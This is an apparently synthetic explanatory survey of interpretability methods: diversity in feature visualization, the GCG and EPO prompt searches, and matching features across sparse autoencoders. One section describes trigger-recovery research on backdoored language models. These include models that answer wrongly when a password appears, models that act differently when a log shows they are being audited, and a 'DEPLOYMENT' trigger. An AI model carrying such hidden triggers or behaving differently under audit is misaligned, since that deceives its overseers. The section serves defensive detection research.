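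Cadena and colleagues simulated a complex cell that slightly favoured one phase but kept at least 80% of its maximum response at all others. Without a diversity term, four of six images converged on the favoured phase. This agreement between restarts hid the cell's most important property, its tolerance to changes in phase, and made it look much like a simple cell. With a diversity weight of $\lambda = 2$, the phases spread out evenly. Larger weights distorted the picture of this tolerance by adding images that excited the cell poorly.

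When a unit's invariances are unknown, researchers can follow a path from one optimized image to another and measure the activation along it. If the activation stays high, the two images belong to one continuous family. In the two-peak example, the activation along the circle falls from 1 at the weaker peak to 0.89 at 63.4°, then rises to 2 at the stronger peak, and this dip separates the facets. Checking only the halfway point, at 45°, would miss the dip because the activation there is 1.41, which is higher than at the weaker peak.

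A dip in activation along one path between two images does not prove that they show separate facets, since another path may avoid the dip. If the images are stripes in opposite phases, black and white average to uniform grey halfway along the straight path through pixel space, and uniform grey excites neither simple nor complex cells. Sliding the stripes sideways instead would keep a complex cell active all the way.

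Real units differ in the same way. Cadena and colleagues took sets of six optimized images, averaged the two images in each of the 15 possible pairs, and restored each average to the original overall contrast. Some VGG-19 units, which respond to a shape that can deform slightly, remained highly active. Units that respond to a texture in any position lost much of their activation, because averaging destroyed the texture.

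To test the texture units fairly, the researchers optimized one image twice as large as the region the unit covers, so that every crop from it would excite the unit. The crops worked about as well as separately optimized images for many texture units, but not for shape units. Each test would have given the wrong result for one kind of unit, so the path has to suit the kind of variation the images appear to show.

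### Natural images and real neurons

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested facets on living neurons. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained networks to predict those responses. For each target neuron, they then optimized one image to produce the highest predicted response, and 20 others to differ from one another as much as possible. Each of the 20 had to reach at least 85% of the highest predicted response, which is stricter than requiring only their average to reach it. On the second day, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons.

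Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the predicted 85%. This is still strong evidence that most of the variety was not an artifact of the predictive network.

To address the problem of created differences directly, the researchers made control images by changing the best image in random directions, and also picked natural image patches that resembled it. Both sets were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. Yet across 318 neurons, the randomly changed images produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and the natural patches 63%. The unit with a single preferred direction would have responded more to the controls, because its activation depends only on how far an image is from the peak. The neurons instead tolerated large changes of particular kinds and responded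 much less after smaller changes of other kinds.

As another check, Ding and colleagues ran more than 41 million crops of photographs through the predictive network. Only 0.006% reached 85% of the highest predicted response, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops closely resembled the varied images but were less diverse. Finding natural images that excite a unit in the same way is therefore good evidence for a facet, but failing to find them is only weak evidence against one, especially in a much smaller collection.

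The team also repeated the synthesis with new random starting images, new initial weights for the predictive network, a different diversity measure and a different network architecture. For 97 neurons, the new images resembled the original varied images of the same neuron far more than those of other neurons, so the shared method alone cannot explain the resemblance.

The varied images suggested that many neurons require a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field, the area of the visual scene that affects them, but accept a texture in any position in another part. The researchers built new images from this rule, which produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images that allowed the texture to shift across the whole receptive field produced only 31%. Using a rule to generate effective new images provides better evidence than showing that a set of images looks coherent,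 because the new images could have failed to produce a strong response.

The team selected most of the neurons in these experiments for their unusually diverse images. A smaller test on randomly selected neurons supported the main findings.

An artificial unit doesn't need a second day of recording because a program can compute its activation on any image exactly. The controls for distance and for resemblance to other units apply in the same way.

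### The objection that visualizations take a different path

An image can excite a unit strongly and still reveal little about how the network processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection in three parts.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualizations. In their modified classifiers, visualizing units produced unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. In one of these networks, starting the search from a photograph instead of noise produced the same misleading images. In such a case, restarts can agree even though the images misrepresent the unit.

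The second part concerns ordinary, unmodified networks. Geirhos and colleagues took ten random classes and made ten visualizations for each, using the output units of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. They then compared how visualizations and photographs activated every earlier layer, using a rank correlation $r$. The results can be put on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

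Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ compares visualizations with photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of one class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. A good visualization of a cat should score near 1, because it should activate the network much as a photograph of a cat does. Scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a cat visualization were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

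Visualizations look strange, so the low scores might simply reflect unfamiliar input. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one containing none of the classes the network had learned. Photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. They concede that visualizations may be even further from the training data than these photographs.

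The third part is a proof that knowing where a function has its highest and lowest values reveals very little about it elsewhere. Suppose two units both output 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1, and always stay between 0 and 1. One stays at 0 until the input reaches ½ and then climbs to 1, while the other climbs to 1 by ½ and stays there. At the midpoint they output 0 and 1, so any single guess there is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The proof covers general neural networks and even much simpler functions. Adding more facets would not remove the problem, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ close to each of them.

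All three parts of the objection have good replies, though the replies limit it more than they refute it. Manipulation requires someone to alter the network, which Geirhos and colleagues themselves expect to be rare. It matters mainly when an outside auditor examines a model whose developer has something to hide.

The proof concerns the worst case. We don't yet know whether ordinary training often produces such misleading units, but experiments with people suggest that it doesn't always. In a 2021 study that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, Borowski and colleagues found that people who had seen a unit's visualizations could predict better than chance which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Real photographs that activated the unit helped them more than the visualizations did.

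The layer comparison is harder to dismiss, but it covers only the output units of one older network and one visualization method. It also bears on whether a facet is relevant to photographs, rather than whether it is real. A facet can be real in the sense that the unit responds to such images, even if no photograph activates the network in that way. Ding's experiment partly answers the objection, since images that merely exploited the predictive network should not have excited living neurons. But those neurons belong to an early stage of vision, and the result may not carry over to a classifier's late layers.

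Even a visualization that passes the comparison can mislead people about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow in a meadow could activate every layer like a photograph and still mislead people into thinking the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

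### Matching photographs instead of maximizing activation

VITAL, the 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues, changes the objective so that the image's activations in several layers resemble those of about 50 reference photographs. For each channel, it sorts each photograph's activations from smallest to largest and averages the sorted lists. It then assigns the averaged values to positions in the new image by rank.

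Suppose the averaged list for a channel is 0, 0, 1, 5 and the new image currently has the activations 3, 9, 2, 8 at four positions. The largest value, 9, should become 5, the next largest, 8, should become 1, and the other two should become 0. The loss is the average squared difference, here 19.5. An image that repeats a pattern many times has too many high values, which increases the loss, whereas ordinary activation maximization often rewards the repetition.

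For hidden units, the program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target. Otherwise, the image for a unit that detects an animal's ear might be full of grass, because animals in photographs often stand on grass.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. For ResNet-50 classes, CLIP identified 67% of them, compared with 69% of real photographs and 7% of images made by the standard method with Fourier coefficients. The advantage was smaller when 42 people answered multiple-choice questions about hidden neurons. They were correct 95% of the time with VITAL and 87% with the standard method.

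VITAL's images also activate their targets, even though the program does not maximize activation. For 90 hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. On average, a VITAL image activated the neuron more than one of these photographs did 56% of the time, compared with 31% for an image from the standard method.

To separate facets, the program reuses the idea from 2016 and clusters image patches that activate the unit, then makes one image from each cluster. One channel of ResNet-50 gave a burrito and a dog's body, and another gave an abacus and bell peppers. MACO, an older method, had blended each pair into a single, confusing image.

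The clusters now have more influence than in 2016, because the photographs set the goal of the optimization as well as its starting point. Restarts with the same photographs can therefore agree closely, even though a different set would produce different images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67% to 47%. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class, so the network's own output did not show that the references were wrong.

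VITAL partly answers Geirhos's objection, but its objective already matches hidden activations to those of photographs, so a high score on the layer comparison would partly reflect that objective. Photographs that the program has not used are a more independent test. If the burrito and the dog's body are both real facets of that channel, new photographs of each should activate it strongly, and photographs that share only their colours or backgrounds should not.

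## How starting text and random choices change the result of prompt search

Two restarts of a prompt search can return texts that share no words, and either text may be gibberish. Their activations are easy to compare, but it is much harder to tell whether the texts express the same idea.

### Where each search draws random numbers

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) improves a prompt by replacing one token at a time. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that its later layers process. GCG calculates the gradient of the target's activation $f$ with respect to the embedding at each position, and uses it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement:

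$$f(\text{new}) - f(\text{old}) \approx (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla f$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current token's embedding was (1, 0) and the gradient was (0.5, 2). Replacing the current token with one at (0, 1) would change the activation by an estimated −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and replacing it with one at (2, 0) would change it by 0.5. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two embeddings, which is often wrong, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It draws some of the shortlisted replacements at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the best.

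Because of this draw, two runs from the same text can diverge in the first round. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared several search methods on prompts of about 10 tokens. Its GCG runs shortlisted 512 tokens per position, or about 5,120 possible replacements, and tested at most 32 of them per prompt in each round. In the first round, the number of replacements tested by both of two runs from the same text would average only about 0.2.

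Beam search needs no gradients. It keeps a set of promising texts, extends each one with several next tokens drawn at random from the language model's predictions, and keeps the best of the longer texts. It never changes earlier tokens, which is a problem when the program reads the target's activation at the last token. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires only on the token "foo". The search produces "foo foo foo", although a single "foo" after better-chosen words might activate the feature more strongly.

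Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), an algorithm from Thompson and colleagues, applies GCG's replacements to several prompts at once, each with its own weight $\lambda$ on fluency. With one prompt and $\lambda = 0$, it is identical to GCG. Every 30 rounds, EPO draws a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6 and discards all prompts except the one that scores best under it. This is another source of randomness, because the draw determines whether the search continues from a more readable prompt or a more strongly activating one.

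In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) added more random moves to EPO when applying it to SAE features of two small language models. Their program used the language model's predictions instead of the gradient shortlist in 20% of cases, and in 10% it also moved a token to another position. These moves can free a search that would get stuck with single replacements alone, but they also give runs with different seeds more ways to diverge.

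### How far apart repeated searches end

Cardoso and colleagues tested four methods on 486 SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. Their own method, ADAPT, runs several separate beam searches, then refines the results with replacements, some guided by gradients and others predicted by the model. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6%, and beam search on 84.0%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different features, so a feature that looks hard to excite may be hard for only one kind of search.

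Part of GCG's advantage over EPO may come from having had more restarts. GCG optimized six prompts separately and reported the best, while EPO's prompts soon became minor variations of one another.

To isolate the effect of chance, the researchers chose 50 features from the last three layers, favoring difficult ones. They ran GCG three times from a text written by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens. Runs from the same start differed only in the random choices made during the search. The median gap between their highest and lowest activations was 0.20 of the dataset maximum, which is the highest activation that any example in a large text collection produced.

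The gap between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs. If final activations followed a bell curve, a typical gap of 0.20 over three runs would imply a standard deviation of about 0.12, and ten runs would span about 0.37. The number of runs also matters when comparing the three-run gap with the spread over Thompson's 60 searches on one Pythia neuron, because 60 draws from a bell curve span about 2.7 times as much as three.

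One likely cause of the variation is noise in the gradient estimate. Cardoso and colleagues tested new replacements along the paths of earlier searches. The replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. A run that happens to draw one of these rare large gains continues from a much better text than a run that misses it.

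The starting text also affected the result, with the model-written start leading to a higher activation than the random start in 62% of comparisons. But the researchers chose these two texts because they had the best and worst average results among the six starts in the main comparison, which included the same 50 features. Two newly chosen starts would probably differ less, and one text of each kind is too few to show that model-written starts are better in general.

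### What a fluency penalty changes

Restarts can differ even more if only readable results count. Thompson and colleagues measured fluency by cross-entropy, which rises as text becomes less predictable and averages 3.7 on ordinary 12-token passages. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the best activation in each of the 60 runs ranged from 0 to 8.6, so some runs found readable text with high activation and others found none.

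The fluency penalty also creates new places for the search to get stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone produces a broken word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation, even when replacing both tokens would improve both scores. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by periodically letting another language model rewrite parts of the prompt. One version kept the quarter of the tokens that activated the target most, along with some random ones, and filled in the rest. It beat ordinary EPO on 60% of SAE features. The paper also reports that EPO often gets stuck even with random restarts.

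Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG at four different strengths to test whether it would keep the search out of narrow local optima full of gibberish. Stronger penalties lowered activations across the 50 difficult features.

Three raters, one of them an author, also judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). A moderate fluency penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings, even though plain GCG usually produces gibberish. Activation mattered more. For GCG, prompts with stronger activations were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645 between a prompt's rating and its activation rank among the strongest dataset examples.

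This correlation means that activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. The true figure for ordinary features may be lower, because the researchers added ten features whose prompts exceeded the dataset's maximum activation, and extreme cases tend to strengthen a correlation. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust the wording of weakly activating prompts, even when they are readable.

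The penalty can also make restarts agree for the wrong reason. Shabalin and colleagues noticed that word fragments such as "increa" and "secon" dominated the beginnings of their prompts. The model assigned these fragments a high probability at the start of a text, so the penalty favoured them whatever the target was. Comparing restarts would have found shared content unrelated to the feature. The researchers solved this by putting the usual opening of a chat before every prompt.

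### Comparing ideas instead of activations

The 0.20 gap measures only the difference in the activation reached. Two runs can reach the same activation with unrelated texts, or different activations with texts that express the same idea.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO twice to find prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog", excluding prompts that contained the word itself. The results they list fall into two families, one including "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" and the other "canine not running is shown by 1". A reader can see a common theme, because "animaux" is French for "animals" and "canine" is close to "dog", but a measure of word overlap would rate these prompts as unrelated.

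In the 60 runs on the Pythia neuron, the prompts that activated it most contained "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo" or misspellings such as "exmaple". At high activations, the runs therefore largely produced the same idea in different words. The results were less clear for a neuron in an earlier layer. Even its strongest prompts mixed technical words such as "nodal" and "subsystem" with numbered list items and the word "depending", and the researchers could not easily say what it detected.

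Much of a prompt may have little effect on the activation. To find the important parts, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how far the activation fell. If every replacement causes a large drop, that exact token matters. Running the same test on prompts from several restarts would show whether the same tokens produce the response in each. For two of the early-layer neurons in the study, the important tokens were mostly near the end of the prompt, so the rest of the text could vary without changing the explanation.

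Raters could also use the scale from the ADAPT study to measure how closely the ideas in prompts from different seeds agree, with prompts for other features as the baseline. A score of 4 means that the right pattern is present in a different form, such as another language, so "ejemplo" would count as a near match for "for example".

Optimized texts can also disagree with dataset examples. Shabalin and colleagues had used dataset examples to label one feature "something is prohibited", but the optimized prompts were more about meetings, and they concluded that their label seemed wrong. Both themes could instead be facets of the feature, which one could test with new sentences about each. Graham and colleagues found a similar case in which the dataset examples suggested a feature for recent celebrities, but optimized prompts about famous people of the past produced higher activations. The search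 appears to have broadened that explanation without contradicting it.

### Why unlike texts can have the same effect

There are far more prompts than distinguishable activations. There are more than $10^{56}$ possible 12-token prompts, and most of them probably leave any given target almost inactive. But even if only one in $10^{40}$ strongly activated it, there would be more than $10^{16}$ such prompts, and they need not be similar.

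Earlier work on continuous prompts found a related problem. A continuous prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input. An optimizer can adjust these vectors smoothly because they need not match real tokens, but different random starts give different vectors. To interpret them, researchers replaced each vector with the nearest token.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading that reading can be. They chose an arbitrary text $t$ and optimized a prompt $p$ of the same length $L$ to solve a task while staying close to the text's embeddings $E(t)$:

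$$\min_p\; \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - E(t)\|^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull toward the text. The experiments tested 62 unrelated texts on five classification tasks, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. On average, the prompts lost less than 2% of their accuracy, and their nearest words overlapped with the unrelated text by about 94%. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, yet its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than the others.

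This happens because all vectors closest to a given token's embedding get the same label, while the network responds to the exact vector. If two tokens lay at 0 and 1 on a line, 0.1 and 0.4 would both be nearest to the first token, but a later layer could still treat them differently. Deeper networks can make more such distinctions. In line with this, the loss of accuracy on one task fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

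*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) cites the mismatch between continuous vectors and real tokens as a reason to search over tokens directly. With real tokens, the network processes exactly the text the researcher sees, but very different texts can still have the same effect. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues found unintelligible prompts that led to outputs similar to those from ordinary prompts. These "evil twins" also worked on other models, so they cannot be accidents of one network's weights.

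Some strange texts appear to carry meaning that people do not recognize. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for strange versions of ordinary text that several models could translate back into the original. Models trained on such versions of instruction data performed as well as models trained on the natural versions.

Two texts with the same effect may work in different ways. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites research in which machine-made prompts often took different paths through a model's layers than comparable natural text. Although such prompts are interchangeable when only the output matters, they can't replace each other in an explanation of how the network produced it.

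### Testing the search against a planted answer

Nobody has a complete list of the texts that activate an ordinary feature. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to behave in a specific way whenever a chosen trigger appears, then checking whether a search recovers the trigger. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), which applied this idea to image networks, warns that naturally occurring flaws may not resemble planted ones.

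The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, used Pythia language models with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 outputs. Contestants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe two scores. The success rate measures how closely the model's output matches the planted output when the model receives a proposed trigger. Recall measures how closely the proposals match the planted triggers themselves:

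$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\max_{k}\ \text{BLEU}(p_k, t_j)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the planted triggers for one output, and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the proposals for it. BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases, and is 1 for identical texts. If an output had two planted triggers, and the proposals contained an exact copy of one but nothing resembling the other, recall would be 0.5. Recall is therefore also lower when a search finds only some of the triggers.

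The best GCG entry reached a success rate of 0.987, but its recall was only 0.167, within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences similar to the known triggers would score through chance overlap. A standard version of GCG had a success rate of 0.068 and a recall of 0.109. Better optimization therefore made the proposals far more effective but did not clearly bring them closer to the planted text.

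In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the winning team, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), reported that when they started GCG at the known triggers, it kept only about a third of them. It replaced the rest with text that made the planted output more likely. More restarts could not have made the search reliably recover the planted triggers, because the objective scored other text higher than most of them.

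The starting text also had an unusually strong effect. Starting from the trigger for an unrelated output was often much faster than starting from random tokens or ordinary text, and sometimes produced the desired output within one to three rounds. The organizers may have somehow linked the triggers inside the model when they planted them. If so, restarts from known triggers could resemble one another because of that change to the model.

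Rounding also affected the results. The team measured a 100% success rate on its own system, but the official scores were 97% and 98%. It traced the difference to 16-bit arithmetic and a different batch size.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the competition and suggests that the gap between success and recall grows with model size, though this is still a hypothesis. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest for code-writing models that also scores success and recall separately.

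Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions incorrectly when a password appeared. EPO recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The researchers attribute this to the search getting no signal until the whole password is present. Without a signal, the search can only guess, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token passwords and 125 trillion three-token ones.

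Prompt search can partly succeed when the trigger is broader. Another model produced a hostile phrase when a prompt mentioned events after a certain date. EPO found texts about Ukraine and the Russian politician Alexei Navalny, and sometimes one token was enough to trigger the phrase. Some prompts mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID, which did not appear in the headlines used to plant the behaviour. On average, the texts scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling the intended headlines, although some clearly shared part of their theme.

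In a third model, the trigger was a system log showing that someone was auditing the model. EPO failed to recover it when the target was the model's wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect the trigger. When they used the probe's direction as the target, the resulting texts were much closer to the trigger and led to wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. A better target fixed what looked like a weakness of the search, but training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an investigator would not normally have.

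A search can also find texts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method found related texts such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. These texts would help a person guess the trigger, but they would all fail a test of effectiveness.

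A text that works but differs from the planted trigger is not necessarily a mistake. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones can produce the planted behaviour. Training on one trigger may therefore create several, though the researcher's list includes only the planted one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on planted triggers, reports that methods for reconstructing triggers can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output.

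### Facets, interchangeable texts and failed searches

Suppose a run on the Pythia neuron ends at an activation of 4 with a text unrelated to the examples. To tell a failed search from a weak facet, a researcher could identify the tokens that matter, hold them fixed, and search over the rest with another method. If the activation rises well above 4, the first search stopped too early, though it may have found a real pattern. If it stays near 4, the text may belong to a weaker facet. The facet is probably real if new sentences that express the same idea in other words reliably activate the neuron more than unrelated sentences of similar length do.

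Substituting one text for another can test whether they are interchangeable. If "ejemplo" can replace "for example" in the same sentence with little loss of activation, counting the two as separate facets would exaggerate the neuron's variety. Thompson and colleagues also found that the combined text "i.e. for example" excited the neuron even more strongly than the separate phrases, and inferred that it responds to several phrases at once. A reader would call this one idea, but the network may detect it in several ways, so the number of facets depends on whether the explanation concerns meaning or mechanism.

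A text can strongly activate a feature without fitting the feature's usual pattern. Shabalin and colleagues studied a feature that responds to repeated tokens, but one of the prompts that activated it most strongly contained the fragment "shenan" only once. They suspected that the search had exploited some other property of that token. A simple check would be to test the feature on ordinary sentences that contain "shenanigans" but no repetition. Even if every restart passed such checks, the result would describe a feature of one SAE, and an SAE trained from another seed might not contain that feature.

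## Measuring agreement between two dictionaries

Two SAEs trained from different seeds produce two lists of directions in unrelated orders. To compare them, a researcher has to decide which directions to pair and how similar a pair must be to count as a match. The score also needs a baseline, because some directions will be similar even between unrelated dictionaries.

### Nearest neighbours

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

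$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. A cosine of 0.7, the most common cut-off for a match, corresponds to an angle of about 46°.

The simplest score for whole dictionaries takes each direction in dictionary A, finds the most similar direction in B, and averages these best cosines over all $F$ directions in A. This is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

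$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Several directions in A can share one neighbour in B, so the score may depend on which dictionary comes first. Suppose A has one direction for French text and a perpendicular one for digits, while B has two copies of the French direction. Going from B to A, both copies have an exact match, so the score is 1. Going from A to B, the French direction has an exact match but the digit direction is perpendicular to everything in B, so the score is 0.5.

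Trained dictionaries do contain near-copies, and the number depends on the similarity cut-off. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore groups similar directions within a dictionary at four cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.9, and reports the fraction of directions that are neither dead nor duplicated. A measure like this is useful alongside MMCS, which does not penalize copies.

### One-to-one matching

The alternative is to let each direction have only one partner. Take two dictionaries with two directions each and these cosines:

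| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, so MMCS is (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875. A one-to-one matching must also use B2. If we match the most similar pair first, A1 with B1, then A2 is left with B2 and the average is only 0.50. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.825, the highest average a one-to-one matching can reach.

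With thousands of directions, there are too many possible matchings to try them all. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the smallest total distance, where distance is one minus the cosine. Here the distances are 0.10 and 0.20 for A1, and 0.15 and 0.90 for A2. Subtracting the same number from a whole row or column lowers the total of every complete matching equally, so it cannot change which matching is best. Subtracting the smallest distance in each row leaves 0 and 0.10 for A1, and 0 and 0.75 for A2. Subtracting 0.10 from the second column then leaves 0 and 0 for A1, and 0 and 0.65 for A2. A1–B2 and A2–B1 are now both zero and no entry is negative, so no matching can have a smaller total. Larger tables need further adjustments of the same kind.

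Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this matching into a score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example, PW-MCC is 0.825. For more than two runs, the researchers average the score over all pairs. Computing time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Their largest comparison, with 65,536 features, took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

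The absolute value in the formula comes from independent component analysis, whose components have no fixed sign. In most SAEs the coefficients cannot be negative, so a direction and its opposite are different features, but PW-MCC would count them as a perfect match. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, show that a published claim about the uniqueness of matches can fail if one step uses signed cosines and another uses absolute ones. The signed cosine is safer for SAEs with non-negative coefficients.

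Runs can recover the true features well and still have a low PW-MCC. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 directions. The dictionaries scored 0.95 when matched against the known features but only 0.77 when matched against each other. Each run had 80 more directions than it needed, and runs can fill these spare directions differently.

The two matching rules usually agree. Gerasimov and colleagues selected the features with a counterpart above 0.7 cosine similarity, first using nearest neighbours and then using one-to-one matching. Both rules selected 97.8% of the features that either selected. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same fraction of shared features with each rule. The choice of rule should matter more when the dictionaries contain many near-copies or differ in size. It can also affect individual features. If the cosine between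 A1 and B2 were 0.60 instead of 0.80, the best one-to-one matching would still pair them, and A1 would fail the 0.7 cut-off despite having a neighbour at 0.90.

### Counting shared features

An average cosine of 0.6 can come from many mediocre matches or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. Paulo and Belrose found a mixture, with one cluster of high cosines and another of low ones, so they counted shared features instead of averaging. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and its cosine with that partner was at least 0.7 in both.

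The encoder condition is stricter than it may look, because a feature's encoder also depends on the other features in its dictionary. For example, two runs might both find the decoder direction (1, 0), while run A also finds (0.6, 0.8) and run B also finds (0.6, −0.8). To measure the shared feature without responding to the other one, A's encoder must point along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), and B's must point along (1, 0.75). The shared feature's decoder directions are identical in the two runs, but the cosine between its encoders is only 0.28.

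Real SAEs show the same kind of adjustment. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean cosine of 0.57 between the encoder and decoder of the same feature in an SAE trained on text embeddings, and lower values for features with close neighbours. But encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated across the runs that Paulo and Belrose compared, so conflicts as sharp as the one in the example are probably uncommon.

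Having the same partner in both matchings is much weaker evidence than a high cosine. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings gave 66.6% of features the same partner, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 cut-off.

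The paired features can have little in common. In a ReLU SAE from the same study, one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights. The SAEs may have shared a seed, in which case the common starting point could account for some of the agreement.

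Even a cosine of 0.7 does not guarantee that two directions represent the same thing. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for both. The stuck SAE in the earlier two-feature example learned such a direction. Matching is also not transitive. A feature in run A can have a cosine of 0.7 with one feature in run B and with another in run C, while those two have a cosine of −0.02 with each other.

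A cut-off also makes small changes look large. Tajfar and Tajfar trained small dictionaries from three seeds on synthetic data with known features. At a standard cut-off, 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds but not others, while the average best cosine changed by at most 0.0054. A small move across the cut-off changes whether a feature counts as recovered but hardly affects the average, where gains for some features also cancel losses for others. The average is therefore a steadier summary of a whole dictionary, but it can stay steady even when different runs recover different features.

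The cut-off affects the fraction of shared features more than it affects how types of SAE rank. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, fewer features reappeared for each type, but the ranking stayed the same. Reporting the shared fraction at several cut-offs lets readers check whether the ranking holds.

### The reappearance rate

With more than two runs, a researcher can also ask how often a particular feature comes back. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and check each of its features against $N$ other runs:

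$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

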